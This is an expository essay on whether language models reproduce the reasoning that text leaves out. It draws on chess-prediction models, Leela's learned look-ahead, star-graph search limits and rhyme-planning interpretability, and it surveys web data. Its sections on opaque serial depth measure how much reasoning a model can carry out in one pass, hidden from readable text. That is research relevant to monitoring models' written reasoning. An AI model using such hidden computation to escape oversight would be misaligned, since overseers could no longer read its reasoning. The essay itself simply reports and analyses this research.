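In *Simulators* (2022), a writer known as janus argued that GPT-style models are best understood as simulators. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this with three older pictures of advanced AI: an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out orders and an oracle that answers questions. Janus held that GPT is none of these. On this view, the network is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text, which janus calls simulacra, are like things governed by those laws. Some simulacra pursue goals, as a chess player does, but in this picture the network does not share those goals.

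Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that current models, while predicting text, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it. These representations influence the words the model predicts.

Someone could accept both claims and still reject the premise that a network must retrace a person's unwritten reasoning to recover their conclusion. A simulacrum in janus's sense develops over many tokens, as each new word changes what can come next. A character may therefore plan on the page while nothing in the network corresponds to the thoughts a real person would have had between the words. Andreas's claim would be true of a model that represents the road planner as someone who wants to reach 31, even if the model then found the route by its own method.

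### Human chess games

Chess is a much better test than ordinary prose. A game record such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" lists the moves but none of the players' thinking. Elo ratings measure each player's strength, from about 500 for a beginner to 3000 for the best professionals. Chess programs, or engines, can identify the strongest move, so researchers can check whether a model predicts the moves people actually play or only the strongest ones. Researchers usually leave out the opening moves to limit how much the model can recall from memory.

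McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether a weakened chess engine plays like a weak person. They limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could search. The weakened versions played worse, but not in the way that weaker people do. They matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version agreed more often with strong players than with weak ones. Leela, which combines a neural network with search, matched 46% at best.

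The researchers then trained nine networks called Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in a single 100-point rating band. These were the same kind of network as Leela's but learned to predict the move a person made. The highest accuracy was 52.9%, and each network did best on players rated close to its own band. The Maia networks also predicted blunders better than Leela's did. Training on human games captured many of the human mistakes that independent computation with a handicap had missed.

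Maia did this without a tree search, in which an engine tries out moves, replies and further replies. When the researchers added a small one, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Club players do look ahead, but this search was designed to find good moves, and it could override the network's estimate of what people play.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept the search closer to human habits. At each step their search explores the move with the highest value of

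Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)

Here Q is how good the move has looked so far, P is Maia's estimate of the probability that a person would play it, N is the number of trials so far from that position, and n is how many of those trials used this move. The constant c sets how much P counts.

In an invented example, after 25 trials a natural-looking move has a Q of 0.5, a P of 0.6 and 19 trials, while a surprising one has a Q of 0.7, a P of 0.1 and 5 trials. With c at 5, the natural move scores 1.25 and the surprising one about 1.12, so the search stays with what people usually play. With c at 1, the scores are 0.65 and about 0.78, so the search picks the surprising move.

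With 50 trials per position, the accuracies on players of three ratings were:

| Player rating | Maia alone | Search, best setting of c | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search therefore improves prediction slightly if it stays close to human habits, but makes it worse if it moves too far from them. The improvement is larger when predicting stronger players' moves, which Jacob and colleagues connect with the intuition that stronger players plan more deeply. Another possible cause is that the strongest Maia network played hundreds of rating points below the people it imitated, so almost any search might correct some of its oversights.

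### Better predictors, with and without search

These accuracies are now history. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced Allie, a transformer with 355 million parameters that treats each move as a token. They trained it on 91 million Lichess games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, followed with Maia-3, whose transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adapts its attention to the way chess pieces move. The systems have all faced the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

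| System | Parameters | Tree search | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 92 million | no | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | no | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | no | 57.1% |

*CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess model that follows plain-language style instructions, still lists Maia-3 as the best predictor of human moves. A score of 57% may be closer to the maximum possible than it sounds. If only 60% of players at a given rating choose the most common move in a position, no predictor can average more than 60% there.

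Search added just 0.2 points to Allie's overall prediction accuracy, and a better network without search later gained far more. Search improved prediction only for players rated about 2300 Elo or higher, but it had a much larger effect on how well Allie played. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search and at 2528 with a search that ran longer wherever the network expected a person to think longer. A network can thus match strong players on more than half their moves and still lose to them, presumably because it fails in the positions where careful calculation matters most.

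The network could at least predict where people would stop to think, since its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with the real ones. Identifying positions that call for thought helps with prediction, but it doesn't require working through the thought itself.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a preprint on predicting the moves of top chess players, uses the results of an engine's search without simulating how the players search. It leaves the Maia-3 model unchanged, takes that model's 16 most likely moves and trains a small network to adjust their probabilities using Stockfish's evaluation of each. In blitz games by people rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson also trained two otherwise identical versions, one with the engine's evaluations and one without. The evaluations lowered the loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to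 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000.

Below 2800, Carlson supplied engine evaluations only for the slower games, so the tiny gains there don't show that search is useless for predicting weaker players. In Go, where the comparison is fairer, search made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs but lowered the loss by about 2% for professionals. The gain for professionals was similar in games from 2014–15 and from 2025, so it probably doesn't come merely from their having memorised engine moves.

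Carlson reads these results as evidence that experts check a few candidate moves by calculation, and that a network trained to recognise likely moves misses this step. That seems right about the experts, but Stockfish calculates differently, examining vastly more positions than a person could. When Carlson replaced it with Leela, whose search works on different principles, the gains were nearly the same up to 3000. The predictor apparently needed the result of the calculation, which either engine could supply. Independent computation therefore helped on exactly the moves where the hidden deliberation mattered most.

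### What a network does when it predicts a blunder

Weaker players are a better test of simulation, because computing the best move isn't enough to predict their mistakes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of Maia-2, a 2024 model that replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. This let them change the rating while keeping the board and the weights the same.

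If Maia-2 simulated a novice who fails to notice a threat, the threat might be harder to find in its activations when it is set to a novice rating. The researchers trained linear probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed between the lowest rating and the highest. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others.

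Next they retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's activations into a choice of move. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating setting. A single linear layer can do little more than reweight the activations, so they already contained most of the information needed for the better move when Maia-2 predicted the blunder.

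Maia-2 therefore seems to predict a novice's mistake much as the second model predicted the pupil's subtraction. It represents the board well and then adjusts how it uses that information. This makes sense for one network that must imitate everyone from beginners to experts, since it can reuse most of the same computation for every rating. One of the original Maia networks, trained only on games by players rated around 1100, might work differently.

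The study didn't measure human novices, who may also notice a threat and then fail to act on it. If they do, Maia-2 would be closer to them than it appears. The 172 concepts describe only the present board, and Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move plans to future work.

Another result fits simulation somewhat better. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 relies on deeper layers when set to a higher rating, and likens this to a finding that human players plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But a network could use more of its layers for strong players without taking the steps those players take.

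### Imitating an engine

In some training sets the hidden reasoner is a program, so we know what kind of deliberation the record omits. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the values that Stockfish assigns to moves. According to *CHSM8*, their 270-million-parameter network reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess without search. The network runs once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value.

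Stockfish gets its values from a search with far too many steps to reproduce one by one in the fixed layers of such a network, so the network must approximate the results another way. It does so very well, solving 94.2% of 10,000 chess puzzles when Monroe and colleagues retested it. Their own newer network has 191 million parameters and was trained on games that Leela had played against itself using search. It solved 93.5% in a single pass, with less than a fiftieth of the computation.

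These scores don't show whether such networks look ahead or have just learned an excellent sense of which moves tend to work. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with its search turned off. They chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves. Then they replaced parts of the network's internal activity to see which parts affected its choice of move. Activity on the squares where later moves in the line would land had an unusually large effect, so the network was using information about moves not yet played.

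Jenner and colleagues didn't work out the network's algorithm, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position. Even when the network looks ahead, this may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets" and concludes that learned priors override look-ahead.

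If Leela's network does compare several lines of play by where they lead, it comes close to a planner in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. It learned from games against itself, by predicting choices made by a tree search that visits hundreds of positions for every move. Its look-ahead happens within one pass and neither simulates a human player nor reproduces that search step by step. Training a network to predict conclusions without the reasoning behind them can apparently lead it to do some planning itself, without simulating a person who plans.

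## How many missing steps a model can supply internally

Leela's chess network, trained on the moves chosen by a much longer search, can look several moves ahead in one forward pass. Similarly, a language model that has to predict a bare answer such as "17" must fit any reasoning the writer left out into the pass that produces that token. The number of layers limits how much reasoning will fit. Training is also a limit, because a network with room for a search may still never learn it.

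### Counting the operations in one pass

The simplest way to measure how many steps a model can perform in one forward pass is to count its layers, but it is unclear what should count as a layer. A normalisation, which rescales a set of numbers, could be its own layer or part of the one next to it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) avoid this problem in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by counting operations instead. They define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations it can perform between one readable piece of output and the next. For an ordinary language model, every written token counts as readable, so the longest chain lies within a single forward pass.

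An operation here is a simple step such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and operations that can happen at the same time count as one. Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, so that layer has a depth of two. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four incoming numbers by their weights at the same time (one operation), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (two operations), and replaces a negative result with zero (one operation), for a depth of four. The output unit does the same without the last step, so its depth is three. The longest chain from input to output is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 operations.

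In large networks, most of the depth comes from additions like these. Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, so adding a thousand numbers takes about ten rounds.

The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs as the network, so the result doesn't depend on how programmers arranged the calculation. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of every possible input and its output could replace a deep network. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Text length makes little difference. The smaller model's bound is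 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only eight operations.

### Why thousands of operations are not thousands of steps

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes rules that give the same 1-billion-parameter Gemma a bound of only 1,954. Under these rules, an operation can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so a multiplication and the addition after it can count as one operation. Since Gemma's internal numbers take up only 16 bits, one operation can also combine four of them. The bound more than halves for the same network, so it isn't a count of thoughts. Comparisons between models under the same rules are more informative, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a publicly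 known model's.

For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network holds for each token, S is the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. The small Gemma has 26 layers, 1,152 numbers per token and a maximum text of 32,768 tokens. The estimate is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed figure.

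A single layer therefore uses about 75 operations, nearly all for adding up long lists of numbers. A network that follows the puzzle's roads one at a time needs a layer for each lookup. After using one layer to prepare the list of roads, this Gemma could follow about 25 of them, far below 1,954.

The number of steps a network can fit into one pass depends on its method as well as its depth. With a cleverer method, the first layer could find the node one road back from every node on the map. The next layer could combine pairs of these results to find the nodes two roads back, and the three after that could reach four, eight and sixteen roads back. Five layers would then cover sixteen roads.

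The count can also rise without any more reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, performs a repeated normalisation twice in each of its 61 layers, with about 100 operations each time. This adds about 12,200 operations, which account for most of the model's bound. Each operation takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't carry out any part of a plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure.

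### Designs that allow longer hidden chains

Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs. Some experimental models, for example, feed their final internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token, so a thousand rounds make the hidden chain a thousand times as long as one pass. Ordinary transformers have deepened slowly by comparison. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a pass. By their count, no open model that reasons in written text exceeds a depth of 17,000 operations.

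Such comparisons depend on what counts as readable. Their rule is that the model must have learned its tokens from material people can understand, such as text, code or images. Its designers must not then add new symbols or continuous states, or retrain it to use the tokens for a different kind of data. Written reasoning that turns into gibberish during later training still counts as readable. They accept this so that they can work out the depth from a model's design before anyone trains it.

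*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the bound on the longest hidden chain of operations can depend on whether a model's intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds, rather than writing one token after another. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. If these intermediate states count as opaque, the longest hidden chain runs through all 48 rounds, and the bound is 608,016 operations, 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary language model with the same underlying network. If they count as readable, the bound is only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

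To find out which figure is more realistic, the researchers rebuilt the lists of numbers using only tokens to which DiffusionGemma gave a probability of at least 3% at each position. Its scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. Most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. DiffusionGemma therefore seems to use the rounds mostly to settle on its wording, although the design would allow a much longer hidden calculation. It tends to stop after 12 to 16 rounds. Engels and colleagues warn that a model with a different design, or with much more reinforcement learning, might have intermediate states that are harder to read.

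The newest commercial models are harder to assess because companies keep their designs secret. Some reporting suggests that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. Knowing the exact depth would not be enough to determine how many search steps the model can do in one pass.

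### Learning a search from answers alone

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how deep a search various models can learn when their training text gives only the answer. They used star graphs, which are puzzles like the one from node 5 to node 31, with its three branches of three nodes each. In their version, the connections run both ways, and the model has to name only the first node on the way to the goal.

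They count each node on a branch as a planning step, so the road puzzle has three. This is one more than its number of lookahead steps, because the planning steps include the first move. They left out two-step puzzles, where the answer is the node next to the goal and a single lookup finds it.

The researchers trained each model on puzzles that all had the same number of steps and the same number of branches, so no model could learn the search gradually from easier puzzles. They started with three steps and added another whenever a model succeeded with at least one number of branches.

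To compare puzzles with different numbers of branches, they used a skill score, which is 0 for guessing among the start's neighbours and 1 for perfect accuracy. With k branches, it is

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A model that gets two-thirds of three-branch puzzles right has a skill of 0.5. The researchers counted a depth as solved only if guessing would do as well at most once in 100,000 tests. With ten branches and 100 test puzzles, a model needed at least 26 correct answers, while guessing would give about ten.

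The smallest model was a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch. The others were large language models that the researchers trained further on the puzzles:

| Model | Training puzzles per setting | Most steps learned | Numbers of branches solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
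| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

None of the models learned to solve six-step puzzles. The large models handled many branches much better than the small transformer did, but they could solve puzzles at most two steps deeper. The small transformer still couldn't reach four steps when given 16 or 32 layers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so it probably didn't stop at five steps because it had too few.

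A better explanation is that searching lowers the loss only when the whole search works. In the road puzzle, a search that goes back one road from 31 finds 8, which is never the right first move. The training records fit this explanation. Models first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which takes no planning. The successful ones then jumped to near-perfect accuracy, while the small transformers that failed went on to memorise their training puzzles.

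This small transformer did better than the networks in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, which failed to learn to plan at all. Those networks had to predict the entire route, which made the Clever Hans cheat possible. This one had to predict only the first node. The branches here were also shorter than any Bachmann and Nagarajan examined.

The exact limits are uncertain. GPT-4o learned five-step puzzles with three, five and ten branches but not with four, and I see no clear reason why four should be harder than ten. Whether a training run learns the search may depend partly on luck, and if so, more runs could raise some of the limits. GPT-4o also had only 100 training puzzles because of the cost. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would make much difference, since a single extra step took models from near-perfect results to guessing.

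### GPT-5.4 without written reasoning

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders train GPT-5.4 further, so the researchers tested it by prompting, with its written reasoning switched off. With no examples in the prompt, it met their standard for up to five steps. With three solved puzzles in the prompt, each showing only the answer, it met the standard for up to seven steps but failed at eight.

Without examples, the model's average skill declined gradually, from 0.96 on three-step puzzles to 0.86 on four, 0.46 on five and 0.19 on six. The six-step result counts as a failure because the model did not meet the strict threshold at any number of branches. But the scores correspond to about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The reported limit of five steps without examples is therefore a little too low.

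Prompting may also understate what a model can do. Sheffield and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to get a model's best performance without written reasoning, and a model asked for an immediate answer may not use its full ability. Training it on the task can solve that problem, but may also give it an ability it didn't have before.

### Finding a search and running one

A model that has learned the search can often run it for more steps than it could have learned by training directly on puzzles of that length. Xu and colleagues took models trained only on five-step puzzles and tested them on longer ones. Qwen3-32B still beat chance at eight steps, even though models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues give eight as the overall limit, but they also report that GPT-4o managed four steps beyond its training depth,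 which would make the limit nine.

The mistakes on longer puzzles suggest that the search often ran out of steps. In 95% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on three-step puzzles, named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the start. In the small transformer, attention also followed the correct path backward from the goal, with earlier layers attending to nodes nearer the goal and later layers to nodes nearer the start. This pattern fits the errors, though it doesn't prove that the network uses what it attends to.

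The researchers then trained models to write the search down. For the road puzzle, this meant writing "31 8 17" instead of just "17". The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved even twenty-step puzzles almost perfectly. The small transformer also solved most puzzles, including twenty-step ones with up to five branches, but failed on some with more branches.

This shows that the puzzle is easy once the steps are written out. It doesn't show that a model could do twenty steps in one pass, because a model that writes out the steps has been trained on every step and gets a new pass for each one.

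Better evidence comes from work that changes the training but still requires an immediate answer. Xu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Saparov and others, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, which trained small transformers on puzzles ranging from easy to hard. The models learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in a single pass. An easy puzzle rewards a short search, and a slightly harder one requires only one more round of the same search, so the network no longer has to find the whole procedure at once.

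In stepwise internalization, which Deng, Choi and Shieber introduced in 2024, a model first learns to write every reasoning step. Its training texts then drop the steps one at a time, starting with the first, until only the answer remains. In the road puzzle, the text would shrink from "31 8 17" to "8 17" to "17", so the model would have to do more of the reasoning at each stage before it writes anything.

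When Xu and colleagues tried this on the small transformer, it learned to solve six-step puzzles with two branches perfectly, compared with three steps when trained on answers alone. It got every seven-step puzzle with two branches wrong. The network had the same eight layers, so the training must have made better use of them. But the method failed on puzzles with at least three branches and four or more steps. Two branches are a special case because a model can follow one and choose the other if the first doesn't lead to the goal.

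Text written by people is more like Saparov's mixture than like puzzles of a single depth. It contains both simple sums like 3 + 4 and long multiplications, and it sometimes shows the working. A language model could therefore learn to do more steps internally on a common kind of problem than The Depth Ceiling's figures suggest. For a rare kind, it may never see enough easy cases to start learning. GPT-5.4 reached only about seven steps on star graphs despite training on a very large and varied body of text, but there is no reason to think that text included many puzzles like these.

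### Two facts in one pass

In the star graphs, all the information needed to answer is in the prompt. Questions in ordinary language often require facts learned in training. A two-hop question, such as one about the climate of France's capital, combines two of these facts. A model that answers without first writing any reasoning must retrieve both in the same forward pass.

Xu and colleagues cite *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, among the evidence that language models struggle with unwritten inferences of this kind. But models sometimes succeed. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, researchers have traced the internal steps behind such answers in both Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, and the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the mechanisms look similar.

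Two hops are fewer than the three steps that even the small transformer learned, so a shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation for the failures. One possible cause is where a network stores facts. It can look up a road in the prompt at any layer, but a fact about Paris comes from weights in particular layers. If the network computes "Paris" only after the layers that store facts about the city's climate, it can't use those facts in that pass. Writing "Paris" first would solve the problem, because the next pass starts again at the first layer.

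Correct answers are also hard to interpret. A web page may mention the climate of "the French capital" directly, and a model that remembers this needs only one hop. Star graphs with random numbers rule out this kind of recall, so they are a cleaner but less natural test of reasoning.

### Choosing a word before writing toward it

A model can also plan what it is going to say. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for this. The first is forward planning, in which the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word. Detecting the later word in the network's activations isn't enough to show planning, since a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6 has future numbers that are easy to detect even though it isn't planning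 them.

Choosing between "a" and "an" before a word like "accountant" is a very short case of backward planning. Among the Qwen-3 models in the study, only those with at least 14 billion parameters reliably predicted "an" when it was correct. The two smallest always predicted "a", which is more common. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were in between. They chose "an" much more often when the researchers strengthened the features for the coming word, so they had part of the mechanism but didn't always use it.

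Something similar happened with numbers. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs were left, but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They failed to use the result of the subtraction when choosing the verb, which comes one word before the number.

Rhymes require planning over a longer distance. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. When they changed which word was active there, the model changed both the ending of its line and the words leading up to it, which meets both conditions.

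The Qwen-3 models planned much less thoroughly. The researchers collected 985 opening lines and asked the models to complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Its internal features showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line, and they suggest that near the end of that line it retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, and the words before it changed too. But the changed words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, since the model succeeded about equally often when it had to finish either version of the line with that rhyme. The models could aim for a sound, but they mostly did not choose the earlier words to lead up to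 it.

There were a few exceptions in the larger models. Some had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", that became active a few words early. When the researchers switched on these features while the models wrote simple stories, the models sometimes produced a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night". This worked only at some strengths, and the features appeared in few of the couplets.

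### When a model knows the rhyme but doesn't use it

*Where's the Plan?* compared 14 models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, on the same kind of couplet. The researchers trained probes on the models' activity at the line break, just before the second line starts. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. Taken alone, this result might suggest that all three models plan the rhyme before starting the second line.

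The researchers then checked whether the models used this information. They ran a model on a first line with a different ending, copied its activity at one position, and inserted it into the run on the original line. If the second line changed to the other rhyme, the activity at that position must have influenced the choice of rhyme.

Replacing the activity at the line break in every layer changed the rhyme in 67% of attempts for Gemma-3-27B, but in at most 7% for each of the other 13 models. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme about three-quarters of the time. These models could retrieve the sound from that word when producing the rhyme. Information about the rhyme was also present at the line break, but they barely used it.

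In Gemma-3-27B, the last word controls the rhyme until about the 30th of 62 layers, when control moves to the line break. Five attention heads, the units that carry information from one position to another, account for most of this transfer. When the researchers altered only the information travelling along this route, the rhyme changed in 57% of attempts, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activity at the line break in the most effective single layer. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of opening lines, but the contrast with the other models is large.

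Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B. It also isn't clear how much Gemma plans, because the experiment showed that it carries the sound of the rhyme forward but didn't test whether it has already chosen a word or builds the line to suit that word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

Looking far ahead in a text and reasoning through many steps before the next word are different abilities, so a model that plans a whole line of verse may still fail at a six-step star graph. To choose a rhyme, which may be about eight tokens away, the model only has to find the last word, identify its sound and then pick a word that matches. A move in the road puzzle is the very next token, but it can depend on a long chain of roads.

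## How common each kind of text is

A model can learn to supply missing steps only if it is trained on enough texts in which supplying them improves its predictions. Writers often leave out steps, but how common this is depends on what one counts.

### Documents, tokens, inferences and bits

A forum page of 1,000 tokens might contain the published limit proof in 200 tokens, with greetings, thanks and a quarrel about notation in the rest. Suppose the proof's author made ten inferences. Nine appear on the page before anything that depends on them, but the bound that gives the 7 in "ε/7" appears only after the 7. The whole page is an example of worked reasoning if we count documents, but only a fifth of it is if we count tokens. The proportion is nine in ten if we count inferences shown before they are needed. Only one of the 1,000 tokens, the 7, depends on a missing step.

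Inferences are hard to count because they have no fixed size. Multiplying 17 by 45 is one step for someone with a calculator and several for a child. The relevant unit for training is the bit, because an omitted step matters only as much as computing it would lower the loss. Measuring that reduction requires comparing predictions of the same word from a model that works out the step and a model that doesn't. Sorting pages is much easier, so the published counts below are in documents and tokens.

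### Why writers leave steps out

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity with a few unspoken rules. Under one of them, the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. A newspaper reports that a price "rose from £40 to £50, an increase of 25%" without showing the division of 10 by 40. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. The standard example is "Socrates is a man, so he is mortal", which leaves out the premise that all men are mortal.

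Writers who follow this maxim leave out what they expect readers to supply, so their omissions should be frequent but short. Predicting "mortal" takes one general fact, and predicting the 25 takes a subtraction and a division. A cooperative writer has a reason to include a step that most readers couldn't work out themselves. This depends on the expected reader, so a writer in a specialist journal may skip a step that would take a student an hour.

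Text also omits reasoning regardless of whether readers can supply it, including discarded scratch work, steps that experts no longer notice, a liar's real reason and the thinking between chess moves. These gaps can be very large, and sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to fill them.

### The de Bruijn factor

We can measure how much a mathematical proof leaves out by comparing it with a formal version, in which a computer can check every step. The length of the formal version divided by the length of the ordinary one is called the de Bruijn factor, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began designing a language for such proofs in the 1960s. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk compared several pairs of texts, compressing both versions first to reduce the effect of long names and extra spaces, and found a factor of about four.

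By that figure, roughly three-quarters of the formal text has no counterpart in the ordinary proof. Some of this extra text consists of declarations that formal languages need but no human reader would want, such as a statement that x is a real number, rather than reasoning the ordinary proof left out. The factor also doesn't count some omitted reasoning, since proof-checking programs fill in many routine steps themselves, and a formal proof, like an ordinary one, leaves out failed attempts.

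Even if we could measure the missing steps perfectly, we would not know how much a predictor could gain from them. Most of what the formal version of a proof adds has no effect on the next word of the ordinary version. In the limit proof, a computer may need a justification for multiplying two inequalities, but a model can predict the line without it. The 7 is harder to predict because its value depends on the missing calculation. A proof could therefore have a high de Bruijn factor but only a few words that are hard to predict.

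### Counting pages on the web

The nearest thing to a large survey is by Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*. They started with 248.4 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed duplicates, non-English pages and low-quality pages. This left 23.6 billion documents with 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,017 tokens each. A small language model then labelled every document in twelve categories, including subject, type of page and "reasoning depth", which grades the thinking steps in the text.

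Each document gets one main label per category and at most one secondary label. A page that works through one problem and gives only the answer to the next is labeled as a whole, and the label doesn't record the steps missing from the second solution. The type of page doesn't show whether steps are missing either. Hojel and colleagues took one of their two lists of types from WebOrganizer, an earlier project that sorted web pages by topic and format. The list includes question-and-answer forums, news articles and product pages, but a forum reply can be a full derivation or a single number.

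The subject labels are more useful here. They mark about 116 million documents, or 0.49%, as mathematics. Hojel and colleagues used these and the other labels to select 29 billion tokens, 0.12% of the total, of good mathematical text that shows reasoning and is technically correct.

Cleaning the data also changes how common each kind of text is. Hojel and colleagues dropped documents of fewer than 50 words, which removes many very short answers. They also dropped documents in which more than 60% of the words contain no letters, unless a classifier judged them likely to be mathematics or code. Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors has no letters, so the collection would include it only if the classifier labelled it as mathematics. Removing duplicates also changes the counts, because the raw archive might contain the same worked solution from a hundred sites.

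### Looking for visible reasoning

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DESIGNER*, searched for reasoning directly. They wanted source material for writing difficult exam questions, so they had a language model score 6.5 billion web texts. A text earned one point for each of the following:

- any reasoning or thinking process
- explicit subgoals, such as "First, we need to find"
- a check of the writer's own work
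- backtracking, where the writer abandons an approach and tries another
- working backward from the goal

They kept only the texts that scored at least three. This strict test selects something narrower than worked reasoning. The search trace from the road puzzle would fail with two points, one for reasoning and one for working backward, even though it shows every step. The published limit proof would probably fail too, but its scratch work would pass, because it starts from the goal and includes the subgoal of bounding |x + 3|. The filter therefore favours texts that show how someone searched for an answer over texts that only show why the answer is right.

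The number of questions gives an estimate of how many texts passed. Liu and colleagues generated one question from each piece of text and kept 1,658,541 web questions after removing near-duplicates and any that overlapped with their tests. Unless they cut many of the texts into several pieces, at least 0.026% of the texts passed, or about one in 3,900. The true share could be much higher, since some of the questions they removed may have come from similar texts that also passed.

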